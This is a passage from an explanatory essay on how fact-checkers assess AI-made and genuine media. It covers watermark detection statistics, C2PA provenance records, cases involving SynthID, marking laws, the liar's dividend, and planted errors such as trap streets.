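where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. For k = 70 this comes to about 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000.

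The developer decides how many matching bits to require. The table shows how two thresholds would affect whether watermarked pictures are detected after editing has corrupted some of the bits.

| Bits that editing corrupts | Marked pictures found, 70 matches required | Marked pictures found, 80 matches required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically all | 99.9% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 56% |
| 30% | 55% | 2% |
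| 40% | 2% | Practically none |

A threshold of 70 suits a newsroom that checks a few hundred pictures a week. A platform that scanned a billion unmarked pictures at that threshold would wrongly flag about 39,000 of them. It might prefer a threshold of 80, which should produce fewer than one false alarm but would miss nearly half of the marked pictures in the second row.

With 70 matches required and 20% of the bits corrupted, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 25,000, enough to raise a 20% suspicion to 99.98%. GPT-5.6 Sol's flags on portraits had a ratio of about 58. The calculation assumes that chance matches are independent. An unusual texture might produce many matches at once, so a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on a large collection of real photographs instead of relying on the formula.

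In text, the watermark goes into the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word from a list of candidates, each with a probability. In a simple version of the method, a secret key and the preceding words divide the candidates into two halves, and the model picks from the favoured half slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary writing uses them about half the time, so the arithmetic is the same as for the 100 bits.

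Text watermarks are less reliable in short messages, because about one in 46 messages of 25 words would contain 18 or more favoured words by chance. Google DeepMind (2024) also warned that thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens its text watermark. It added that factual answers leave little room for a watermark, since a model asked for the capital of France has only one correct word to choose.

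### What a provenance record contains

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one. The camera then lists the hash with other details, such as its model and the time of capture, and signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

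A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that checkers already trust, that a public key belongs to a particular camera maker or software company. A separate timestamping service can confirm that the signature existed by a certain time, in case the camera's clock was set wrong.

If a picture editor crops the photograph, the old hash no longer matches. A compatible editing program computes a new hash, writes an entry for the crop, attaches the camera's earlier record and signs the result with its own key. This adds the crop to a list of edits that a reader can follow back to the camera.

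To check a record, the reader's software computes the hash of the file it received, compares it with the hash in the record, checks the signature and looks up whether a trusted organisation issued the certificate. If every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the record, what they stated about the file, and that nobody has changed the file since. If the hashes don't match, somebody has changed the file since the last signature, perhaps only by resizing it.

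A provenance record does not establish that a picture is true. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene, and the photographer can still give it a false caption. AI generators can also sign their output. ChatGPT's images come with Content Credentials, so the presence of a record does not prove that an image is a genuine photograph. OpenAI warns in its help page, *Provenance signals (Content Credentials, SynthID) in OpenAI-generated content*, that these signals do not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited or "presented in the correct context".

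Few cameras sign their pictures so far. In May 2026 Canon launched a signing system for newsrooms on two of its professional cameras, with Reuters as the pilot partner, according to PhotoWorkout (2026). According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, the Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach Content Credentials in its own camera app, and the company was extending this to video on three generations of Pixel.

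A record can also disappear easily because it sits beside the picture in the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways to lose it. For this reason, OpenAI decided to use SynthID watermarks as well. A watermark holds far less information than a record, but it is more likely to survive a screenshot because it sits in the pixels.

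### SynthID in use

OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 and to its audio at the end of July. Google said in May that it had marked over 100 billion images and videos, and by October the total had passed 180 billion.

The best-known success for watermarks came in July. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky had gone into hospital on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. On 7 July an X account posted a picture of him in a hospital bed with tubes across his face and gown. The next day the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it. The watermark had survived even though people had been sharing the picture on Reddit and X as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026).

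In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) ran the picture through OpenAI's own checking tool, which identified it as OpenAI's work. Several headlines had credited it to Google, which invented the SynthID watermark it contained. If somebody had made the same picture with ChatGPT in April, it would not have contained SynthID, and fact-checkers would have had to rely on its errors. Payne lists four: tubes and wires that connect to nothing, waxy skin, distorted machines in the background and a blurry hand. The tubes are fairly good evidence, but the skin and the blur could also come from compression or a beauty filter. The watermark was stronger evidence than all four errors together.

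Fact-checkers now use the mark routinely. In September, Full Fact used it to trace a picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026). Full Fact also found SynthID in both the picture and the sound of four videos of Muslims praying in streets lined with UK flags. A separate mark in the sound can help if somebody puts an AI-made soundtrack on genuine footage.

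When McConnell's office published a photograph of him that same month, people called that AI-made too. The absence of a SynthID watermark could not settle the matter, since many generators do not use SynthID, so PolitiFact asked an expert, who thought the version on the senator's website was a crop of a larger picture. A signed record from the camera would have been much more useful here than any watermark detector.

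### Faults of the mark and faults of the chatbot

Until October 2026, most people could check for Google's watermark only by asking a product such as the Gemini chatbot. Asking a chatbot adds a source of error, because it has to call the detector, receive the result and report it correctly.

In January the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave three different answers when reporters uploaded the White House picture. Gemini first answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, and the reporters published a story on that basis. A few hours later it called the same picture an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID.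 On the third attempt it answered that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI.

The second answer looks like the chatbot's error, because Gemini described the woman as "stoic" although the reporters had asked about the version in which she is in tears. The contradiction between the first and third answers is harder to explain. Either the detector gave two different results for the same file, or Gemini misreported at least one of them. Google told The Intercept that it could not reproduce the first answer and never explained it.

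Lead Stories found a clearer fault in July. In *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk describes four tests with genuine and generated pictures and videos. Gemini gave the second file in a chat the same result as the first, whichever he uploaded first. It labelled a genuine photograph AI-made when it followed a generated one, and did not flag a generated one that followed a genuine one. Starting a new chat for every file avoided the problem, which suggests the fault was in the chatbot and not the watermark. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's tests seemed to confirm this.

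That fault does not fully explain the January answers. The first time, the reporters uploaded three files together, and Gemini's verdict on the third, the composed version, differed from its verdict on the first two.

Even a low chatbot error rate can cause far more false flags than the watermark check itself. If a chatbot reports the result for the wrong file once in 50 queries, and half of those wrong files contain a watermark, it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked pictures. That is about 250 times the rate in the 100-bit example, and it lowers the likelihood ratio of a flag from 25,000 to about 100. A flag is still good evidence, but a careful checker would now want to run the file again in another tool.

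The third problem may lie in the detector. On 7 October Google opened a separate SynthID Detector to everyone, which people can use without asking a chatbot. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

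Chance matches are an unlikely explanation. At a false-alarm rate of 4 in 100,000, Full Fact would have needed to test about 127,000 unmarked images before expecting five false alarms. SynthID's real rate could be different, but the comparison suggests a fault with a specific cause. Some of the images may also have passed through an AI editing feature without the politician knowing, since a staff member may have retouched them or a phone may offer such edits with one tap. A SynthID mark means that an image was made or edited with AI, so a brightened sky could produce the same result as an invented scene. A fact-checker would write a very different article depending on which explanation was correct.

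### Lost, removed and forged marks

Watermark checks can fail after a picture is cropped or screenshotted. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) includes a small test in which Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's generator, while OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT picture but missed a screenshot of it. The watermark in the McConnell deepfake had survived screenshots, so survival seems to vary from picture to picture. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), Reuters found in July that Meta's checking tool missed some of the company's own pictures after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

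These were accidents of ordinary sharing. People may also try to remove watermarks on purpose, and EBU Spotlight notes that internet users already offer tools they claim remove SynthID. Provenance records can also be forged. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image-signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken, and then revoked the certificates it had issued. Revoking a certificate limits the damage, but it also leaves honest photographers with records that readers should no longer trust, much as John Drewe's planted papers cast doubt on the genuine ones around them.

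A forged watermark on a genuine photograph could be as harmful as a missing one on a fake, because a picture of a real crime would then be identified as AI-made. If a checker finds a watermark in a picture that footage from several independent cameras supports, they should suspect the watermark or the detection tool before rejecting the event.

### Platforms that drop the record

A camera's signature does not help readers if a social network deletes it on upload. Two tests from October 2025 suggest that platforms often fail to label AI-made media. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video was not real. The publication Indicator posted several hundred AI-made items on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%.

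Both tests are more than a year old, and they measured labels on AI-made items. Labels for genuine photographs matter just as much for provenance, and the plans for those are recent. Google said in May 2026 that Instagram would start to label pictures signed by a camera, beginning with those from Pixel phones. The Gemini app has also been able to read Content Credentials since May, and Google planned to add this feature to Search and Chrome.

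### Marking laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

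The Act also requires organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes to label them visibly, but it exempts private people. The Commission gives the example of somebody who generates deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, which covers a good part of the fakes that fact-checkers deal with. The generator's provider still has to mark those pictures, but nobody has to label them visibly for viewers. Standard editing is exempt from the marking duty.

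A voluntary EU code explains how companies can comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs among the providers. People can download some of Black Forest Labs' FLUX generators. Anthropic now watermarks text from new Claude models, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark does not encode the customer's identity or prompt. OpenAI announced in October that it would extend its marking to text in the EU.

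The European rules still have two gaps. The first is that detection does not have to work across companies until 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. At present a checker may have to try one company's tool after another, because Gemini recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's tool only its own, even though both companies use SynthID. The second is that platforms which only pass on other people's content do not count as users of the AI system, according to another law firm, William Fry. The Commission encourages these platforms to preserve marks but does not require it.

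California's rules took effect in the same week of August as Europe's, as Barnes & Thornburg notes. California's go further on platforms, because a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to show users provenance data and bars them from knowingly removing it, starting in January 2027. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata since September 2025.

Laws like these mostly bind companies that can be found and fined. They should raise the share of casual fakes that contain a mark, since most people use a well-known app with its default settings. They are likely to have much less effect on state propaganda offices and fraud rings.

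### What a missing mark means

OpenAI's developer guide explains that a negative result from its checker means only that OpenAI found no supported signal in the file. The picture may still have come from another company's model or an older OpenAI model, or it may be a copy that has lost its mark. People can easily mistake a negative result for evidence that a picture is authentic. iMagazine's Polish article *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) calls Google's public detector a trap because a forger could use a clean result as a certificate of authenticity.

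Finding no watermark is more reassuring when a larger share of fakes would have a detectable one. If 60% of fakes come from generators whose marks the checker can read, and the mark survives in 80% of those, the detector finds 48% of all fakes. A checker who initially saw a 20% chance that an item was fake should lower that to about 12% after a clean result. But if forgers choose generators without marks, so that the detector finds only 10% of fakes, the checker should lower it only to about 18%.

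Open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious choice for a forger who wants to avoid watermarks and provenance records. The company that made the model may ship it with a watermark, but it has no control over copies on other people's computers, and whoever runs the model can leave out the provenance record. Visible errors are more useful here, because downloadable generators have tended to make more of them than the best commercial ones. Looking for errors can therefore catch some fakes that watermarks and records miss, and vice versa, though this may not last as downloadable generators improve.

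### The three methods on the same questions

| Question | Looking for contradictions | Watermark | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a positive result show? | An external contradiction shows that the claim is false; a large internal one suggests AI | A participating company's tools made or edited the item | Who signed the file, what they stated, and that nobody has changed it since |
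| What does a negative result show? | Little, and less as generators improve | Little, unless nearly all generators add marks | Almost nothing while few cameras sign their pictures |
| Who has to cooperate? | Nobody, though the checker needs records of the place or event | The generator's developer and whoever runs the detector | Makers of cameras and software, and the platforms |
| What about open-weight generators? | The method still works | The user can leave the mark out | The fake has no record, but genuine pictures can still have one |
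| Do better generators weaken it? | Internal checks, yes; external checks, much less | No | No |
| Does it help with miscaptioned media? | Yes, if the check is external | No | Sometimes, if the recorded time or place contradicts the caption |

Watermark detection doesn't depend on how realistic a picture is, so a perfect generator's images are as easy to catch as a poor one's if both generators add the same mark. But AI that helps people write software may also help them find ways to strip or imitate marks, which would weaken watermarking.

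Watermarks do not help against miscaptioned media, which made up most of the misleading images in the Community Notes collection. According to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026), AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. A provenance record can sometimes expose a false caption. If a photograph of a February march has a signed time of capture, a reader who opens the record can see that it does not show the march of 16 May. This works only if the record has survived, and a person who wants to mislead has good reason to post a copy without it.

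### Whether provenance should come first

One argument for building verification around provenance is that generators keep improving. Developers can try to fix any visible error, and the best AI pictures of a cracked phone screen already fool human judges. A digital signature stays secure however realistic fakes become, as long as the signer keeps the key secret and nobody breaks the mathematics behind it. Provenance can also help show that a real picture is genuine. Netanyahu's coffee video would have been easier to defend if the phone that filmed it had signed the file, although people already convinced he was dead might have called the signature fake too.

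Software can also check a signature in a fraction of a second, so a newsroom could check every incoming picture. By comparison, geolocating a single video can take an experienced checker hours.

When OpenAI welcomed the EU's code in June, it conceded the main objection, which is that metadata gets removed, watermarks degrade, and labels "only help where people encounter content". The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* raises another, that such measures do nothing about pictures made with other companies' tools. A forger can also post a picture without a signature, and it won't stand out because the great majority of honest people post pictures without one too.

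The size of this problem depends on how many genuine pictures come with a record. Suppose that 5% of genuine pictures have a valid camera record, as does one fake in 10,000. A picture with a record is then almost certainly genuine, but a missing record is very weak evidence of a fake. If a checker thought there was a 20% chance that a picture was fake, finding no record would raise that only to 21%. If 90% of genuine pictures had a record, a missing one would be strong evidence and would raise the chance from 20% to 71%.

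Advocates of provenance hope to reach that second world, which would be much harder for forgers. But out of a thousand pictures, 200 of them fake, 80 genuine ones would still arrive without a record. They would come disproportionately from people with old phones, from places where platforms or governments strip the data, and from witnesses who removed it themselves because a time, a place and a camera model could help the police find them. An editor who rejected everything unsigned would lose those 80 pictures. To tell them apart from the 200 fakes, the editor would have to go back to checking maps and weather, comparing other people's footage and phoning witnesses.

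## Errors made on purpose

A checker who compares a picture with a map is usually looking for an accidental mistake, but people can also add errors deliberately, either to make a fake look ordinary or to make a genuine picture look fake. They can also claim to see an error that isn't there, which takes no editing.

### Ordinary flaws in fakes

Han van Meegeren cracked the paint on his forged Vermeers because a smooth surface would have looked suspicious. Makers of synthetic media could use grain, typing errors or poor resolution in the same way, if people take such flaws as signs of a real camera or a human writer.

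Some people do treat imperfections as evidence that an item is real. About a hundred of the Reddit comments that Elmas collected mentioned imperfections such as film grain or natural wear, and only 11% of those concluded that the item was AI-made, compared with 53% of all comments. However, Elmas reserved that category for arguments that an item was real and counted complaints about overly smooth pictures separately, so the 11% mostly follows from the definition. The small number of comments in the category suggests that few people on the forum argued this way.

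An experiment with video points in the opposite direction. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Americans watched a genuine video of an actor explaining how viruses work. Some viewers saw it with a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over the original. Of those viewers, 74% thought somebody had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw it untouched. The credibility rating was 5.8 out of 7 with the overlay and 6.2 without it. In a second experiment with a milder version of the effect, 63% and 10% thought the video had been altered.

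The 74% were technically right, because the overlay was a digital alteration, but their answers don't show whether they thought the actor or the speech was invented. The team also did not test grain or typing slips, which are more familiar than a ghostly double image and may arouse less suspicion.

Documented cases of AI-made fakes with flaws added on purpose are scarce, partly because an added flaw looks like any other. Blur in a fake may come from the forger, the generator or repeated sharing. TechRadar's *Can we really tell what's made by Sora 2?* warns that a messy look makes errors in AI video harder to spot, and this holds whether or not the mess is deliberate. Tan's study of legal evidence comes closest to a test. Its fakes imitated the clumsiness of real snapshots, and the best of them fooled the volunteers. But the study had no tidier fakes for comparison, so the clumsiness may not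 have been the reason.

Forgers can easily make roughness useless as a sign of authenticity by adding flaws on purpose. If 40% of genuine pictures are grainy but only 10% of fakes are, grain has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, and seeing it should lower a 20% suspicion that a picture is fake to 6%. Once forgers add grain to 40% of their fakes, the ratio is 1 and the suspicion should stay at 20%. Blur and grain can also hide real errors, so that checks of hands, lettering and shadows catch fewer fakes.

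### Genuine media made to look fake

A person who appears in a damaging video has a reason to make it look AI-made. Adding a distorted hand or a generator's logo to a copy might discredit the video among people who never see the original. When fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2025) examined a clip with the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, they warned that anybody could add such a logo to authentic footage. They confirmed that the clip was AI-made using Google's own record, which labelled it "Made with Google AI".

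Clear cases of somebody adding errors to real footage to discredit it are hard to find, but genuine media often come to look fake by accident. A poor copy made Netanyahu appear to have a sixth finger. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder, 2025), lawyers increasingly submit authentic videos that they have enhanced with AI. In 2024 a judge in Washington State refused to admit an AI-enhanced phone video in a murder trial, although the original recording was real.

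Even a common technical fault can arouse as much suspicion as a deepfake. When Wegmann and colleagues delayed the sound of their genuine video by one second, 41% of viewers thought somebody had altered it. In a separate experiment, 42% thought so when the team replaced the actor's face with a synthetic one. (The face came from a 2023 generator, and a current one would probably look more natural.)

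Deliberate cases may be rare because an accuser seldom needs to edit anything. Somebody else's bad copy will do, or just a denial.

### Claims of errors that are not there

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made. As proof, he said the shiny side of her plane reflected no people. *Deepest Fakes* (2026) notes that the claim was false, and many others had filmed the same crowd. The plane's side is curved, so it does not reflect like a flat mirror and may show little except the nearby tarmac.

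The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. The tactic is older than good generators. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, dismissed recordings of his offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. In 2023, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, an Indian politician called embarrassing audio of himself AI-generated, though research teams agreed that at least one clip was authentic. The same year, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to dismiss a video as a deepfake.

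Claiming that a video is fake can help the person who makes the claim even if it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on international criminal trials, points out that a commander who does this may delay the case, force an expensive dispute between experts or reduce the weight that judges give to the video. Prosecutors may need weeks to answer a claim made in one sentence.

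### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The main evidence on whether voters reward such claims comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The politician supported the false claim either by arguing that nobody can know what is true any more or by blaming political opponents.

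Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows the gain from a false claim compared with silence, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that used both text and video. A gain of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

| Form of the scandal | Date | Appeal to uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
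|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Video | November 2022 | No reliable gain | 0.14 |

For text, the gains were fairly large for a single statement. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript and no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% after a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became a little more favourable. In the last experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, although earlier experiments with a vaguer question had found no clear change in belief.

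It's less clear that the existence of fakes caused the gain. Schiff and colleagues also compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and found no reliable difference. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so part of the gain may be what liars have always got from denial. In another experiment by the same team, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

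The seemingly reassuring results for video come from a time when few people had used an image generator. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a liar's dividend for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, compared with 3.0 each after the apology.

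However, an apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so it probably lowered the scores by itself. The experiment had no group that received no reply, so it cannot show how much the lie helped the politician and how much the apology hurt. The team's own analysis suggests that the apology mattered more, because a stronger belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores.

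The ratings of the clip itself may be more worrying. People rated one politician's genuine clip on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 "undecided" and 7 "technically manipulated". Those who had just read an apology in which he supposedly admitted the clip was real gave it an average of 4.1.

None of these experiments tested a denial that pointed to a specific supposed error, such as a sixth finger. Such a denial might persuade more people than a general complaint about deepfakes, but it also gives fact-checkers a specific claim to disprove. According to Chowdhury, the analyst Tal Hagin saw little benefit from disproving such claims in the Netanyahu case, because when one piece of evidence was disproved, people moved on to the next.

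### The effect on the likelihood ratio

The table applies each tactic to the check from the first section, which flags 60% of fakes and 5% of genuine items. As before, the starting probability that an item is fake is 20%, and the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate errors | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
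| Grain and blur hide half of the errors in fakes | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| Somebody adds an error to one genuine item in ten | 60% | 14.5% | 4.1 | 51% |
| Checkers accept a false claim of error for a fifth of the items that had passed | 68% | 24% | 2.8 | 41% |

False claims do the most damage here because they require no skill and can affect any item. But they work only if the checker accepts them, so a checker who demands a sharp copy and a clear fault can keep the ratio near 12. The other two tactics change the media itself, so even a careful checker will find an added sixth finger.

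A bare denial is also weak evidence that a video is fake. If 95% of people deny a fake video of themselves and 70% deny a genuine one, a denial is only about 1.4 times as likely when the video is fake, and should raise a 20% suspicion to 25%.

### Contradictions with an independent record

Odd-looking details lose value because anybody can add them to a picture, or see them in one, without changing its factual content. A contradiction with an independent record is harder to exploit. Anyone with a map can refute a fake that shows the Arc de Triomphe at the end of the Mall, whether or not the forger put it there on purpose. The check described earlier flags 10% of fakes and 0.1% of genuine items, a ratio of 100. If forgers planted such errors in more of their fakes and the check flagged 20% of them, the ratio would rise to 200.

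Someone who wanted to bury a true story could release a fake about it with a deliberate error, so that exposing the fake would discredit the story. It is difficult to prove that anybody has done this, but a fake can have a similar effect without a plot. In September 2004 CBS News broadcast memos, supposedly from the early 1970s, that criticised George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. Bloggers noticed that the typeface and spacing matched the default settings of Microsoft Word, which was good evidence against the memos but not evidence about what Bush had done. CBS later conceded that it could not authenticate the documents. Nobody has established who made them or why, but the scandal drew attention away from other reporting on Bush's service.

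Independent records also protect genuine media from false claims that it is fake. ILTA, a legal technology association, argues that a deepfake claim soon stops being believable if many people filmed the event separately and their videos agree. By the earlier figures for a mass rally in London, finding strangers' footage is about 48 times as likely if the rally was real as if it was fake. A checker who was 75% sure the rally was fake because of an apparent error should be about 6% sure after finding such footage.

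### When somebody alters a copy

This protection can fail when someone deliberately adds an error to a real photograph. Suppose a witness photographs a police officer beating a man, and someone spreads a copy in which the street sign shows a name that doesn't exist in that city. A checker who compares the sign with a map will correctly conclude that the copy is false, but readers may then conclude that the beating never happened.

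If such copies made up only 1% of the genuine items that reached a checker, the map check's false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. Its ratio would fall from 100 to about 9, and a flag would justify 69% confidence that an item was fake, down from 96%. Contradictions with the record therefore remain useful against forgers who want their fakes believed, but are much less useful against people who want genuine pictures disbelieved.

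The first remedy is to search for other copies. An earlier upload with the correct sign would show that somebody changed it later. Footage from another camera could confirm the beating without showing whether the sign was altered. But the witness may have been alone and may not have posted the picture before the altered copy spread. If the witness then publishes the original, a sceptic can answer that a forger has corrected a mistake. Checking the sign against a map would not resolve this, because a corrected fake would match the map too.

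Proof that the version with the correct sign came from the camera, or at least existed before the other one, would settle the matter. A signed camera record with a trusted timestamp would provide this proof, and a reliable person who received the file earlier and kept it might too. In the interview with Chowdhury, Sam Gregory said that human rights groups now get conflict footage validated in advance because they expect others to challenge damaging evidence as AI-made.

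### Trap streets and invented words

Some publishers put errors into their work to catch people who copy it. A mapmaker may draw a nonexistent street, known as a trap street. If a rival's map shows the same street with the same name, the rival almost certainly copied it, since a surveyor would have found no street there. The 2001 *New Oxford American Dictionary* included the made-up word "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities, and the word later appeared on Dictionary.com.

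The same reasoning applies to the missing letter in the Gospel of Jesus's Wife, although the error in the online edition was accidental. Two people can independently misspell a common surname, so a shared misspelling proves little, but they will not independently invent the same street.

Such traps may catch few copyists, but when they do catch one, the evidence is nearly conclusive. In 2011 Google revealed that it had set up fake results for about 100 nonsense search terms, and that Microsoft's search engine Bing had later returned the same results for seven to nine of them. Chance could not explain those matches.

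Watermarks rely on the same principle, because the maker plants an arbitrary pattern that nobody would produce by chance. The lyrics website Genius used something between a deliberate error and a watermark. It mixed straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics in an order that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and reported in 2019 that the pattern had turned up in Google's search results. Twenty apostrophes, each straight or curly, allow about a million patterns. Unlike a trap street, neither the apostrophes nor a watermark in an image misinforms anybody.

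A planted error, like a watermark, shows where something came from but not whether anyone did wrong. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, the telephone company Rural had put invented entries in its phone book, and four of them appeared in a directory published by its rival Feist. The court still ruled for Feist, because nobody can own facts such as a person's phone number. Planted errors and watermarks also stop working once a copyist knows what to remove.

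Planted errors can also make the records that checkers use unreliable. In the 1930s, mapmakers at General Drafting invented a place in New York State called Agloe. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, they suspected copying, but Rand McNally could point to a real Agloe General Store at the spot, whose owner had taken the name from a map. A checker who compares a genuine photograph with a map that contains a trap street may find a contradiction that the mapmaker created, which is one more reason to consult a second map.
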